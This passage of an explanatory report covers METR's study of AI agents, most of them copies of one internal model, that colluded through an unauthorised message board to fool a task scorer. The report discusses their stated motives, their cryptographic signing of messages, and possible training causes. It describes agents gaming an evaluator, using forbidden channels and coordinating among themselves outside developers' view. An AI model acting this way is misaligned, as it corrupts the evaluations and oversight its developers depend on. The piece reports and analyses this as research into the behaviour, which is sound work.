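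Concern for others was not the main reason for joining the attack, either. METR used an AI system to sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned an interest in the scorer and 21 mentioned a wish to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the help went from copy to copy. Kin selection would predict this, but almost any willingness to help would have had the same result, because there was hardly anyone else to help. When the agents spoke of "exact duplicates", they meant agents with the same task, not the same weights. Near the end, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically because they worried about impostors, so running on the same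 model evidently did not make them trust one another.

Copies may also find it easier to cooperate even if they don't favour each other. METR noticed that agents understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and reader were the same model working on similar tasks.

At least four explanations fit the record. Agents with impossible tasks shared a goal, since any trick that fooled the scorer would help them all. Requests from other agents may have looked like instructions. The agents' talk of "peers" and the "collective" could come from human writing about teams. Training may also have rewarded cooperation directly; one researcher told METR that agents had been trained to work with others in certain cases.

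The effect of that training would depend on how it assigned credit. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Crediting each agent only for its own score would have strengthened the habit of reading the boards and asking for help, while shared credit could also have strengthened the habit of helping other agents even when this lowered the helper's own score.

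METR could not decide between these explanations because how the behaviour arose in training was outside its agreed scope. Brennan and colleagues also write that the observations "do not establish how the agents acquired their behavior". Most of the records came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so they cannot show how many of the tens of thousands of others ignored it or never found it. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and warned that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. That could have made the cooperation look nobler or better organised than it was.

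METR has called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and says that its own researchers cannot use it. With access to the model, its earlier checkpoints and the training records, investigators could find out when the agents began to help others to their own detriment, whose rewards were credited to them in training, and whether they would do the same for another company's model.
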